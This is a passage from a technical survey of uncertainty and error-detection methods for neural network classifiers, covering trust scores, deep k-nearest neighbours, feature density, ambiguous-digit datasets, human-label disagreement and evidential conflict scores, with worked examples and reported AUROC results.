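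Suppose a hidden representation has two values and each class has a Gaussian distribution. The mean is (0, 0) for cats and (6, 0) for dogs, and both classes have a standard deviation of 2 in the first value and 1 in the second. The last column gives the probability of the more likely class under these two Gaussians.

| Input | Hidden representation | Distance to cats | Distance to dogs | $-\ln q$ | Probability |
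|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.52 | 0.82 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2.00 | 3.61 | 5.21 | 0.99 |
| C | (3, 0) | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.66 | 0.50 |
| D | (6, 0.5) | 3.04 | 0.50 | 3.34 | 0.99 |

Any prediction for C has a 50% chance of being wrong, yet both distance and density rate B as more uncertain. The class probabilities depend on the difference between the squared distances:

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{cat}\mid h)}{p(\text{dog}\mid h)} = \tfrac12\left(d_{\text{dog}}^2 - d_{\text{cat}}^2\right)$$

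Adding the same amount to an input's squared distances from both classes makes the input less familiar without changing its class probabilities. Distance therefore contains information that the probabilities lack, but it can fail to show when two classes are almost equally likely.

### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, include that contest by dividing one distance by another:

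$$\xi(x) = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

Each distance is measured to the closest training image of the class, and a low score suggests an error. If the network predicts cat, but the nearest cat is 4 units away and the nearest dog is 2, the trust score is 2/4 = 0.5. Distances of 40 and 20 would give the same score, so being far from all the training data does not by itself lower it. The method also works with distances to class means. In the earlier example with A, B and C, this would give C a score of 1, B 1.8 and A 2, so C would be the most likely error.

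One bad training image can distort a nearest-neighbour distance. If a dog image mislabelled as a cat lay 0.5 units from the input, the score would rise from 0.5 to 4. The method therefore first removes a fixed fraction of each class, the images farthest from their tenth-nearest neighbour in that class.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues proved that, given enough data and well-behaved classes, a sufficiently low score means that the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class. They point out that the score may still fail to detect errors, because even the optimal classifier is often wrong where classes overlap.

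In "To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier", the trust score found errors more precisely than the classifier's own confidence on five small datasets, for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. On small images of digits, however, the advantage shrank as further training made the network more accurate. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the trust score gave little or no improvement over confidence, and the paper describes the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. Computing distances from the logits, from the layer before them or from a compressed version of that layer made little difference.

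### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, check whether training images support a prediction at every layer. Their method, DkNN, works on an already trained network:

1. Find the new image's $k$ nearest training images at each layer, as Font and colleagues' method does. The experiments used $k = 75$.
2. For each class $j$, count the neighbours from all layers whose label is not $j$. This count, $n_j(x)$, is the nonconformity of class $j$.
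3. Compute the nonconformity of the true class for a separate set of labelled images, the calibration set.
4. For each class, find the share of calibration images whose nonconformity is at least $n_j(x)$. Predict the class with the largest share, and report that share as the credibility of the prediction.

Suppose a network has three layers and $k$ is 5. The neighbours of a new image are three cats and two dogs at the first layer, four cats and one dog at the second, and five cats at the third. The nonconformity is 3 for cat and 12 for dog. If ten calibration images have nonconformities of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 6 and 13, three of the ten are 3 or higher, so the credibility of cat is 0.3.

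DkNN also reports a confidence, which is 1 minus the second-largest share. Only one calibration image reaches 12, so that share is 0.1 and the confidence is 0.9. The prediction therefore has high confidence but low credibility, because the training data provide much stronger evidence against dog than for cat.

The calibration set makes the counts easier to interpret but adds no information to the ranking. A higher nonconformity can never give a higher credibility, so ranking predictions by the number of neighbours with other labels would work just as well, with fewer ties.

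DkNN differs from disagreement between internal classifiers in two ways. An internal classifier learns boundaries between classes and produces probabilities for any input, while DkNN looks up the labels of the nearest training images. DkNN also pools the neighbours from all layers instead of comparing the layers. With six neighbours at each of three layers, one image's neighbours might be all cats at two layers and all dogs at the third, while another's might be four cats and two dogs at every layer. Both images have a nonconformity of 6 for cat because each has six dogs among its neighbours, although the majority class changes between layers only for the first.

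DkNN also does not measure how far away the neighbours are. An image far from all the training data still has 75 nearest neighbours at each layer, and if they all belong to one class, its credibility is high. In practice, unfamiliar images often have neighbours with mixed labels. When Papernot and McDaniel gave an MNIST network letters in computer fonts, credibility averaged 6% and MSP 33%. For CIFAR-10 images given to an SVHN network, the averages were 15% and 52%.

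These averages do not show that credibility ranks inputs better than MSP. Credibility was also spread over the whole range for ordinary SVHN images, while MSP was almost always above 0.8. Papernot and McDaniel plotted accuracy at each level of credibility for ordinary images, but the plots do not show whether credibility detects errors better than MSP. DkNN also makes its own predictions, which sometimes differ from the network's, so a test on the network's errors would use the credibility of the class that the network chose.

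In *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst interpret neighbours from several classes as a sign that an image is ambiguous. They attribute this uncertainty to limited training data, but the labels could equally be mixed because the classes overlap, which more data would not change.

An image can have neighbours from the wrong class even in the raw pixels. In Baldock and colleagues' study, for example, birds against a blue sky had airplanes as neighbours from the early layers onwards. A misclassified image therefore need not start out in the correct class and be moved towards the wrong one by some layer, which is the assumption behind checking every layer.

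Some apparent errors with high credibility were labelling mistakes in the dataset. Papernot and McDaniel searched MNIST and SVHN for images that DkNN confidently placed in a class other than the labelled one, and found a 4 labelled as a 9 and a 5 labelled as a 1. A low uncertainty score is appropriate for such images, even though the usual evaluation counts it as a missed error.

### Which layer to read

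Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, compared densities from different layers of the same network. They compressed the activations at each layer, then fitted a mixture of five Gaussians to each predicted class. They used the negative log density from each mixture, $-\ln q(h)$, to measure epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of the class probabilities implied by the mixture to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

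Researchers rotated MNIST digits and added noise to SVHN images in small steps. Densities from early layers identified the altered images as unfamiliar after smaller changes. Uncertainty estimates based on densities from later layers behaved more like those of a deep ensemble and followed the network's loss of accuracy more closely.

The table shows AUROC for separating ordinary test images from unfamiliar or altered ones, using $-\ln q(h)$ from four layers of a ResNet-18 and an ensemble of ten networks. STL-10 is another collection of object photographs.

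| Training data | Unfamiliar or altered images | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.934 | 0.907 | 0.976 |
| SVHN | SVHN rotated by 90° | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.689 | 0.918 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.091 | 0.736 | 0.723 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 0.790 | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.651 | 0.806 |

No layer was best in every experiment. Early layers of a convolutional network represent local details such as edges and colours, which rotation barely changes, so densities computed from those layers mostly did not distinguish the rotated digits. For the CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC at the first layer was 0.042, meaning that house numbers were nearly always rated more typical than the CIFAR-10 test images. Postels and colleagues connect this to a known weakness of models that estimate the density of raw images.

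Layer 34 has ten values and the network has ten classes, so the layer appears to be the logits. If so, the best results for rotated digits and for house numbers came from an output-based measure, though a more complex one than MSP.

Their experiment closest to misclassification detection used the second score, the entropy of the class probabilities. They discarded the most uncertain predictions and measured accuracy on the rest. Later layers gave results similar to softmax entropy, but early layers could do much worse, as with the SVHN network. Postels and colleagues suggest that the large number of activations in early layers makes their density hard to estimate.

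*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compresses and normalises the activations at intermediate layers, then fits a Gaussian to each class. It uses Bayesian logistic regression to predict classes from the same layers.

### Feature collapse and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

A classifier benefits from ignoring details that don't distinguish its classes. As a result, an unfamiliar image can end up with the same hidden representation as a training image. Researchers call this problem feature collapse, and Pearce and colleagues call it feature overlap. Suppose a layer computes $h = x_1$ and ignores a second input value, $x_2$, which is near 0 in all the training data. An input with $x_2 = 100$ then has the same representation as a training input with the same $x_1$, so no distance or density computed at that layer can tell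 them apart.

Mukhoti and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, try to prevent collapse during training. Their method, DDU, uses a network with residual connections, in which each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. It also applies spectral normalisation, which limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix and therefore how much the matrix can stretch distances. If a block computes $h + g(h)$, and $g$ multiplies distances by at most $\kappa < 1$, then for any two inputs $h$ and $h'$,

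$$(1-\kappa)\lVert h-h'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h+g(h)-h'-g(h')\rVert \;\le\; (1+\kappa)\lVert h-h'\rVert$$

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound keeps similar inputs together. Only the lower bound prevents collapse, since a network that mapped every image to one point would satisfy the upper bound. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) also combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian density. It uses the upper bound to justify the normalisation, as protection against meaningless changes in the input.

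The lower bound is weak in deep networks. With $\kappa = 0.5$, ten blocks could shrink a distance from 10 to 0.01 without violating it. The bound disappears if $\kappa$ is 1 or more, which looser limits allow. In *Probabilistic Skip Connections*, for instance, the networks with spectral normalisation used a limit of 3, which may discourage collapse but cannot rule it out.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) removes a layer that compressed the representation to 25 values, because compression increases the risk of collapse. It also extends the limit on stretching distances to batch normalisation, a rescaling step that can stretch them by itself. On two-dimensional data, the unrestricted network's uncertainty stayed low far from the training points, while the restricted network's uncertainty rose there. Pearce and colleagues caution that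 such two-dimensional examples may be a poor guide to results on images.

After training, DDU fits one Gaussian to the hidden representations of each class, without using examples of unfamiliar data. For a new image, it computes the density $q(h)$ and the entropy of the softmax probabilities. If the density is low, the user should distrust the prediction whatever the softmax probabilities are. The user can rely on the softmax to show whether the image is ambiguous only if the density is high. In the cat and dog example, density would flag B, and entropy would flag C. To rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, one would still have to combine the two numbers into a single score.

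Preserving more information about the input does not necessarily make density a better guide to errors. Postels and colleagues trained networks with an extra penalty for failing to reconstruct the input from a hidden layer. Larger penalties made density more useful for detecting unfamiliar datasets. They also made it more sensitive to differences that did not cause errors, so it flagged more rotated digits and noisy house numbers even though the network's accuracy on those images hardly changed.

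### The convex hull of the training data

Gaussians impose a shape on each class. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, instead uses the convex hull of the training representations, which contains all their weighted averages with non-negative weights. He measured each test image's distance to the hull and to the nearest decision boundary in the 64-unit last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network.

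All the test images lay outside the hull, but usually close to it. The first image, a cat, was 0.51 from the hull and 2.55 from the boundary. A picture of a bird between parallel wires was 2.14 from the hull and only 0.37 from the boundary. When Yousefzadeh removed the wires, these distances changed to 0.61 and 1.23, which suggests that the wires had made the image unusual for the network.

The boundary was closer than the hull for 21.7% of all test images. Since the network was more than 90% accurate, it must have classified over half of these images correctly.

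*An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) turns the comparison into a score with four parts:

$$\zeta(x) = \left(\frac{(d_{\text{hull}}+\varepsilon)(d_{\text{gap}}+\varepsilon)}{d_{\text{boundary}}\; d_{\text{classes}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $d_{\text{hull}}$ is the distance to the nearest class's convex hull, and $d_{\text{gap}}$ is the distance to the nearest training image, which can be large even inside a hull if the data have a hole. The distance to the nearest decision boundary is $d_{\text{boundary}}$, and $d_{\text{classes}}$ is the difference between the distances to the two nearest class hulls. The constants $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ are positive. A simpler version keeps only the hull and the boundary:

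$$\bar\zeta(x) = \left(\frac{d_{\text{hull}}+\varepsilon}{d_{\text{boundary}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and a negligible $\varepsilon$, the first cat would score 0.2, and the bird would score 5.7 with the wires and 0.5 without them.

Part of this score comes from the output. In the last hidden layer, the distance to the boundary between two classes is the difference between their logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. If the weight vectors are evenly spread, that length is the same for every pair of classes, and $d_{\text{boundary}}$ ranks inputs in the same order as the logit margin. Any new information would have to come from the other distances in the score.

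The choice of $\varepsilon$ also affects the ranking, contrary to the 2023 paper. Suppose one input has a hull distance of 0 and a boundary distance of 1, while another has distances of 1 and 3. Their simpler scores are 0.10 and 0.37 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but 1 and 0.67 with $\varepsilon = 1$, so the order reverses.

The paper proposes using the measure to withhold doubtful predictions, but its results section is only a placeholder, so it doesn't report what share of mistakes the measure catches or how the measure compares with MSP.

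### Errors in familiar places

Input D in the cat and dog example lies almost at the centre of the dogs. If D is actually a cat, none of the scores in the table would reveal the network's error. D has the smallest Mahalanobis distance and the highest density of the four inputs, its probability of being a dog is 0.99, and its trust score, using class means, is about 6. DDU would also accept the prediction, because D would have high density and low entropy.

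A density score can therefore separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones very well and still rank errors poorly. Suppose a network makes 50 errors on a test set. Ten are on strange images that the score ranks as more uncertain than every correct prediction, and the other 40 are on ordinary-looking images that it ranks no better than chance. The AUROC for detecting errors is then $(10 \times 1 + 40 \times 0.5)/50 = 0.6$, even if the same score separates house numbers from the test set almost perfectly. If most of the 40 lie near the centre of a wrong class, as D does, the AUROC could fall below 0.5. A test set with more strange images would raise the AUROC, so the result depends on the mix of errors as well as on the score.

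Measuring distance to the predicted class instead of to the whole training set helps when an image lies close to a different class, but not for D, which lies close to the predicted class. This may be why the change helped so little on ordinary images once Shin and Kim combined distance with MSP.

An earlier layer might still place D among the cats. The overall density would also be high there, because the mixture adds up all the classes. But a trust score computed at that layer would be below 1, and DkNN would find many neighbours that are not labelled as dogs. Neither method would detect the birds against a blue sky.

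## Inputs that mix two classes

Input C in the cat and dog example lay exactly halfway between two classes. Researchers make similar inputs by blending images, and ordinary datasets also contain some. These inputs seem a natural test for uncertainty measures because they contain evidence for more than one class. However, they can be difficult for several reasons, and some have no correct answer, so a classifier can't misclassify them.

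### Which mixed inputs have a correct label

Mixed-class inputs come in four kinds:

- **Pixel blends** average two images pixel by pixel. A blend of a 3 and an 8 looks like a double exposure. Nobody wrote a digit, so there is no correct label, and an experimenter can only choose one by convention, such as the digit with the larger share.
- **Latent blends** come from a generative model, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. Averaging the lists for a 3 and an 8 can produce one clean shape that could be either. No single label is correct, but a probability for each class can be reasonable.
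- **Images with two objects**, such as a photograph of a cat beside a dog, have two correct labels. A dataset with one label per image still counts one of them as an error.
- **Natural images on which people disagree** often have one correct label. A blurred photograph of a deer shows a deer, even if some people see a horse. For a facial expression, the majority opinion may be the only standard available.

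*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as truly ambiguous if more than one class has a probability above zero for it. This depends on the task, not on the network, so an input on a network's decision boundary can still be clear to a person. A picture of a shoe given to a digit classifier is invalid, not ambiguous.

True ambiguity is rare in MNIST. Weiss and colleagues looked through the 300 test images with the highest softmax entropy and picked out only 18 as possibly ambiguous. Some of the others were not recognisable digits, and some were clear digits that were difficult for the network.

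### Generating ambiguous digits

Because natural examples are scarce, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues generated a dataset called Ambiguous-MNIST. They trained a generative model on MNIST and made new digits, either from random points in its latent space (the space of compressed lists) or by blending the lists of real digits. An ensemble of five small networks then selected the images. The aim was high entropy in the ensemble's average prediction $\bar p$, but low mutual information:

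$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Here $H$ is entropy and $p_m$ is the prediction of network $m$. If two networks both give probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), the mutual information is 0, and the image counts as ambiguous. If one gives (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average prediction is the same but the mutual information is 0.69. The networks are confident but disagree, which suggests that the uncertainty comes from gaps in what they learned.

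Choosing test images by their entropy favours uncertainty scores based on entropy. Weiss and colleagues designed an image generator, AmbiGuess, to avoid this bias. They trained a separate generative model for each pair of digits, because a model of all ten might place the 4s between the 0s and the 7s, so that a blend of 0 and 7 would look like a 4. Each model learns to keep its two classes in separate clusters, and the ambiguous images come from the gap between them. Another part of the model estimates the probability of each class, and the test set has 10,000 images for which the two probabilities differ by at most 0.25.

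Networks trained on both ordinary and generated digits chose the labelled class for 53% of the test images that mix two classes. The labelled class was among their top two predictions for 98% of these images, and their top two predictions were the two intended classes for 95%.

People may disagree with the labels of generated digits. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, recruited 480 people to relabel selected images from MNIST and Ambiguous-MNIST. For each image, the annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. Their labels matched the original ones for 97% of the MNIST images but only 67% of those from Ambiguous-MNIST. Pavlovic and colleagues also found that some Ambiguous-MNIST images appeared in both the training and test sets, which can inflate results on that dataset.

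### Three explanations for diverging transformations

Suppose an image $x_A$ of one class gradually turns into an image $x_B$ of another as the mixing ratio $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1:

$$x_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,x_A + \lambda\,x_B$$

Novak and colleagues' path between digits showed larger Jacobians and more switching units among the blends than near the digits themselves. There are three possible explanations. The blends may be ambiguous, they may lie near the network's decision boundary, or they may simply be unlike the training data. Each predicts a different pattern of divergence, whether divergence means stretching or a change of local transformation:

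| Explanation | Two classes | Two images of one class | An image and random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous input | Peak where people find both classes equally plausible | Low throughout | Low until the digit becomes hard to read |
| Near a decision boundary | Peak where the network changes its answer | Low unless the answer changes | Peak wherever the answer changes |
| Unlike the training data | Broad peak near $\lambda = 0.5$ | Broad peak near $\lambda = 0.5$ | Rise towards the noise |

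For blends of two classes, all three explanations may predict a peak near the middle. Pairs for which the network changes its answer elsewhere are more informative. Suppose the margin of class A over class B is $10(0.3-\lambda)$, so the answer changes at $\lambda = 0.3$. The factor $p(1-p)$ in the Jacobian of the probabilities is 0.25 there but only 0.10 at $\lambda = 0.5$. The distance from the blend to the nearer of its two original images is

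$$\min(\lambda,\,1-\lambda)\;\lVert x_A - x_B\rVert$$

which is still largest at 0.5. A peak at 0.3 would therefore favour the boundary explanation over unfamiliarity. To separate it from ambiguity, an experimenter could test several networks with different boundaries and ask people to label the blends. Under the boundary explanation, the peak should move with each network's boundary, while people's judgments stay the same.

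The distance formula also affects the control with two images of one class. If a 4 and a 9 are 10 units apart but two 4s are only 6 apart, the midpoints are 5 and 3 units from the nearest original. Less divergence between the two 4s could then be due to the shorter distance, so the images in both pairs should be the same distance apart.

An experimenter also needs to check the predicted class along the path, because even a path between two images of the same class can cross decision boundaries. *Neural Expansion* (2026) follows straight lines from training images to test images of the same class. The network predicts the correct class all the way along some of these lines, but on others its prediction changes several times.

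Blending a digit with noise also makes the digit fainter. Blending it with a black image controls for this. If black pixels have the value 0, the black blend just multiplies the whole input by a positive number, which doesn't switch any unit on or off in a ReLU network without offsets. Any switching in the noise blend must then come from the noise.

No published study appears to have measured divergence at each mixing ratio with both the same-class and the noise control. Novak and colleagues came closest. They tested a path through digits of three classes, a path through three digits of the same class, and a random path very unlikely to pass near any real image. Networks were much less sensitive near the training data than far from it. But blends of the same digit tend to be clearer, farther from a decision boundary and more like real digits than blends of different digits, and any of these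 differences could explain low sensitivity there. The random path also doesn't show what happens as noise gradually replaces a digit.

Some evidence suggests that unfamiliarity can matter even when an input does not mix two classes. *Understanding Open-Set Recognition by Jacobian Norm and Inter-Class Separation* (2022) compares known classes, which a network has learned, with unknown classes, which are missing from its training data. The average size of the Jacobian came to differ between the two groups during training. The difference grew with the number of known classes and correlated strongly with how well the network detected unknown ones. This does not rule out the boundary explanation, since images from unknown classes may also lie near a boundary.

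### Entropy and density on Dirty-MNIST

Ambiguity and unfamiliarity are easier to separate if the network has already trained on ambiguous images. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* trains networks on Dirty-MNIST, which combines ordinary MNIST with Ambiguous-MNIST. The trained networks then received clear digits, ambiguous digits, and pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, so only the clothing was unfamiliar.

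| Measure | Separates clear from ambiguous digits | Separates digits from clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | Yes | No |
| Feature density, ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | No | Yes |
| Feature density, LeNet or VGG-16 | No | No |

Entropy was higher for ambiguous digits than for clear ones, but for clothing it could take almost any value. Networks trained on the same data could give very different entropies for the same unfamiliar input. Density did not distinguish ambiguous digits from clear ones, and it separated clothing from digits only in the network with spectral normalisation.

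*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* also reports that as the training set grew, density rose while entropy stayed roughly the same. One would expect this if density reflects epistemic uncertainty and entropy reflects aleatoric uncertainty.

Some distance scores can't distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. An earlier method, DUQ, measures how close an input is to the nearest class centre, with closeness falling exponentially with squared distance. Suppose the centres for the digits 4 and 9 are 6 units apart and closeness is $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest centre. An ambiguous digit halfway between them has a closeness of $e^{-4.5}$, or about 0.01. An unfamiliar image 3 units from the centre for 4, on the side away from 9, has the same closeness.

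The Dirty-MNIST experiment supports using entropy to detect ambiguous inputs and density to detect unfamiliar ones, but it does not test whether either measure identifies individual misclassifications. The ambiguous digits also favor entropy because they were selected partly using the ensemble's entropy.

### Sixteen uncertainty scores on ambiguous digits

Weiss and colleagues used AmbiGuess for a broader comparison of 16 uncertainty scores on four network architectures, again trained on ordinary and ambiguous images. The table gives the average AUROC for separating ordinary test images from three other groups. The corrupted images are distorted digits, and the invalid images are pictures of clothing.

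| Score | Ambiguous digits | Ambiguous clothing | Corrupted digits | Invalid images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Dissector | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Density for the predicted class | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
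| Ratio of distances | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Of these scores, Dissector comes closest to measuring disagreement between layers. It trains a small classifier on each layer, measures how strongly each classifier supports the final prediction, and takes a weighted average. It detected ambiguity well, but slightly less well than entropy, which needs only the output. The two were about equal on corrupted and invalid digits. Dissector had a clearer advantage on clothing images deliberately altered to cause errors, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.61 for entropy.

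Distance and density measures did much better on unfamiliar images than on ambiguous ones. Their AUROCs for ambiguity were below 0.5, so ambiguous images tended to score as more typical of the training data than ordinary images did. This can happen because the training set contained similar ambiguous images. Generated images may also vary less than real ones, which would place them in denser regions.

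The ratio of distances divides the input's distance from the nearest training image of the predicted class by that training image's distance from another class. The trust score is similar but uses the input's own distance from another class, so it directly compares how close the input is to each of the two classes.

These AUROCs are for detecting ambiguous images, not errors. If the network classifies 97% of 10,000 ordinary digits correctly and 53% of 10,000 ambiguous ones, a score that perfectly separates the two groups but ranks images at random within each would have an AUROC of 1 for detecting ambiguity but only 0.79 for detecting errors.

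### How training on blends changes a network

The networks in these experiments were trained on ambiguous images, which affects how they treat blends. Mixup, a common training method, does something similar by taking a weighted average of the pixels in two random training images and giving the blend a target with the same proportions. For instance, an image that is 60% cat and 40% dog has a target of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog.

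The usual training loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the target. If $\lambda$ is the share of dog, a network that fits the blends perfectly gives dog a probability of $\lambda$. The margin between its two logits is then

$$z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{cat}} = \ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

This margin is −2.2 at $\lambda = 0.1$, 0 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 2.2 at $\lambda = 0.9$. The logits depend linearly on the last hidden representation, so that representation must also move gradually between the two classes, and blends fill part of the gap between the cat and dog clusters.

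Training on blends removes the peak in stretching along the path. As $\lambda$ changes, the probability of dog changes at a constant rate of 1, while the logit margin changes at a rate of $1/(\lambda(1-\lambda))$, which is 11.1 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 4 at $\lambda = 0.5$. The logits therefore stretch the path least where the classes are balanced. A network trained without blends might instead have a margin of $20(\lambda-0.5)$. Its probability would change at a rate of 5 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and less than 0.01 at $\lambda = 0.1$. A measure of stretching could therefore work on one network and fail on another with similar accuracy on ordinary images.

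Weiss and colleagues compared networks trained with and without ambiguous digits, though their images were blended in latent space and they measured outputs, not hidden representations. Networks trained only on ordinary digits ranked the intended two classes as most likely for only 32% of the ambiguous test digits, compared with 95% for networks trained with ambiguous ones. They were also less uncertain about the ambiguous test digits, with an average entropy of 0.73 compared with 1.22. Training on ambiguous digits had little effect on results for ordinary ones, where accuracy fell from 97.4% to 97.0% and entropy rose from 0.10 to 0.15.

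Pavlovic and colleagues found that networks easily learned the generated labels of the blended images in Ambiguous-MNIST, but their confidence did not follow human uncertainty. Networks trained on the annotators' label distributions matched human uncertainty better.

### Photographs that divide people

For natural images, researchers can measure ambiguity by asking many people to label the same picture. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, used two datasets labeled this way. CIFAR-10H contains the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each with labels from 51 people. FER+ contains small photographs of faces. For each photograph, up to ten people each chose one of eight expressions, such as fear or surprise.

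One study fine-tuned eight pre-trained networks on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10H and FER+, and compared their uncertainty with the entropy of the human votes on each image's label. The rank correlation for single networks was between 0.24 and 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and between 0.41 and 0.55 on FER+, with either maximum softmax probability or entropy as the uncertainty measure. Averaging the entropies of all eight networks gave correlations of 0.36 on CIFAR-10H and 0.57 on FER+, only slightly above the best single network. The study did not test any measures built from internal representations.

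| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators agree | 35.7% | 28.0% |
| All eight networks agree | 83.5% | 56.3% |
| Annotators disagree but networks agree | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| Errors among these images | 8 of 5,044 | 103 of 1,195 |

Singh and Pakrashi consider it a serious failure when only the annotators disagree, because a system would decide these cases automatically when people might want a review. But on CIFAR-10H, the networks classified all but eight of these 5,044 images correctly, so their confidence was appropriate for predicting errors.

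Many disagreements on CIFAR-10H were also slight. A single dissenting vote among 51 gives a normalised entropy of 0.04. Most disputed images had an entropy well below the dataset's average of 0.075, so probably only one or two people chose a different label for each, perhaps by mistake.

The FER+ results show that disagreement between networks can help predict errors even if it is a poor guide to human opinion. Among the images that divided the annotators, the networks' majority prediction was wrong on 9% of those where all the networks agreed and 36% of those where they did not.

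The training labels may explain part of the difference between the datasets. The FER+ networks trained on the majority vote of several people, while the CIFAR-10 training images had one label each. In both cases, the network did not learn how divided people were about an image.

### Conflict and ignorance

When a network gives two classes equal probabilities, there may be strong evidence for both or little evidence for either. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Visual Recognition by Evidential Modeling of Confusion and Ignorance*, train a classifier to separate these cases. Instead of probabilities that must add up to 1, it produces a separate plausibility $q_i$ between 0 and 1 for each class. The belief in a class is high when that class is plausible and the others are not, and ignorance is high when no class is plausible:

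$$b_i = q_i \prod_{j \ne i}(1-q_j), \qquad \text{ignorance} = \prod_j (1-q_j)$$

The remainder, $1 - \sum_i b_i - \text{ignorance}$, is confusion. With two classes, cat and dog, the results are:

| Plausibilities | Belief in cat | Belief in dog | Confusion | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

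The second and third rows have the same beliefs for opposite reasons. A blend of two known classes should resemble the second row, and an image from an unknown class should resemble the third. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with blends of two known classes and with one unknown class.

On misclassified CIFAR-10 images, the confusion between the predicted class and each other class identified the correct class with an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.634 for a score based on differences between softmax probabilities. The test included no correctly classified images, so it does not show how well confusion detects errors.

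*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar distinction to models that answer questions about images, without further training. A logit adds up contributions from many hidden units, so contributions of +5 and −5 give the same logit as no contributions. The method keeps positive and negative contributions separate.

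For each possible next token (a word or part of a word), the method adds up the supporting evidence $e_j^+$ and the opposing evidence $e_j^-$ from the last hidden representation. It then converts these totals into a share of support $\eta_j^+$ and a share of opposition $\eta_j^-$, and computes two scores:

$$\text{conflict} = \sum_j \eta_j^+\,\eta_j^-, \qquad \text{ignorance} = \sum_j e^{-e_j^-}$$

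Conflict is high when the same token has strong support and strong opposition. With only two possible tokens, the formulas give:

| Supporting evidence | Opposing evidence | Conflict | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 | 1.05 |
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 |

The method averages each score over all the tokens in an answer. Huang and colleagues tested it on four models and four kinds of failure. Hallucinations are answers that don't match the image, and jailbreaks are inputs designed to elicit harmful answers. Adversarial images contain small changes designed to cause errors, while unfamiliar images differ from ordinary ones in style or quality. The table shows the average AUROC for separating incorrect from correct answers:

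| Failure | Conflict | Ignorance | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.742 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.757 | 0.665 | 0.752 |
| Adversarial images | 0.836 | 0.861 | 0.717 |
| Unfamiliar images | 0.894 | 0.948 | 0.694 |
| Average | 0.812 | 0.783 | 0.707 |

Entropy of the output probabilities was the best other method for detecting hallucinations. It was nearly as good as conflict overall and clearly better on one of the four models (0.755 compared with 0.611). Ignorance had a much larger advantage on unfamiliar images, reaching an AUROC of 0.999 for two models. Values this high need checking because the questions had yes-or-no answers. If "yes" were correct for most of them, a score that only distinguished "yes" from "no" would separate right from wrong answers very well. Comparing only answers with the same word would rule this out.

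It is also unclear what the conflict and ignorance scores measure. The ignorance formula omits supporting evidence, so a token with strong support and no opposition does not reduce the score. The formula for evidence has a more serious problem. The evidence from hidden unit $i$ for token $j$ is $A_{ij}z_i + B_{ij}$, where $z_i$ is the unit's activation. The published solution sets $B_{ij} = -(A_{ij} - \bar A_i)\,z_i$, where $\bar A_i$ is the average of $A_{ij}$ over all tokens. The evidence then equals $\bar A_i z_i$, which is the same for every token. If the experiments used this formula, conflict could not measure competition between possible answers, although it might still help detect errors for another reason.

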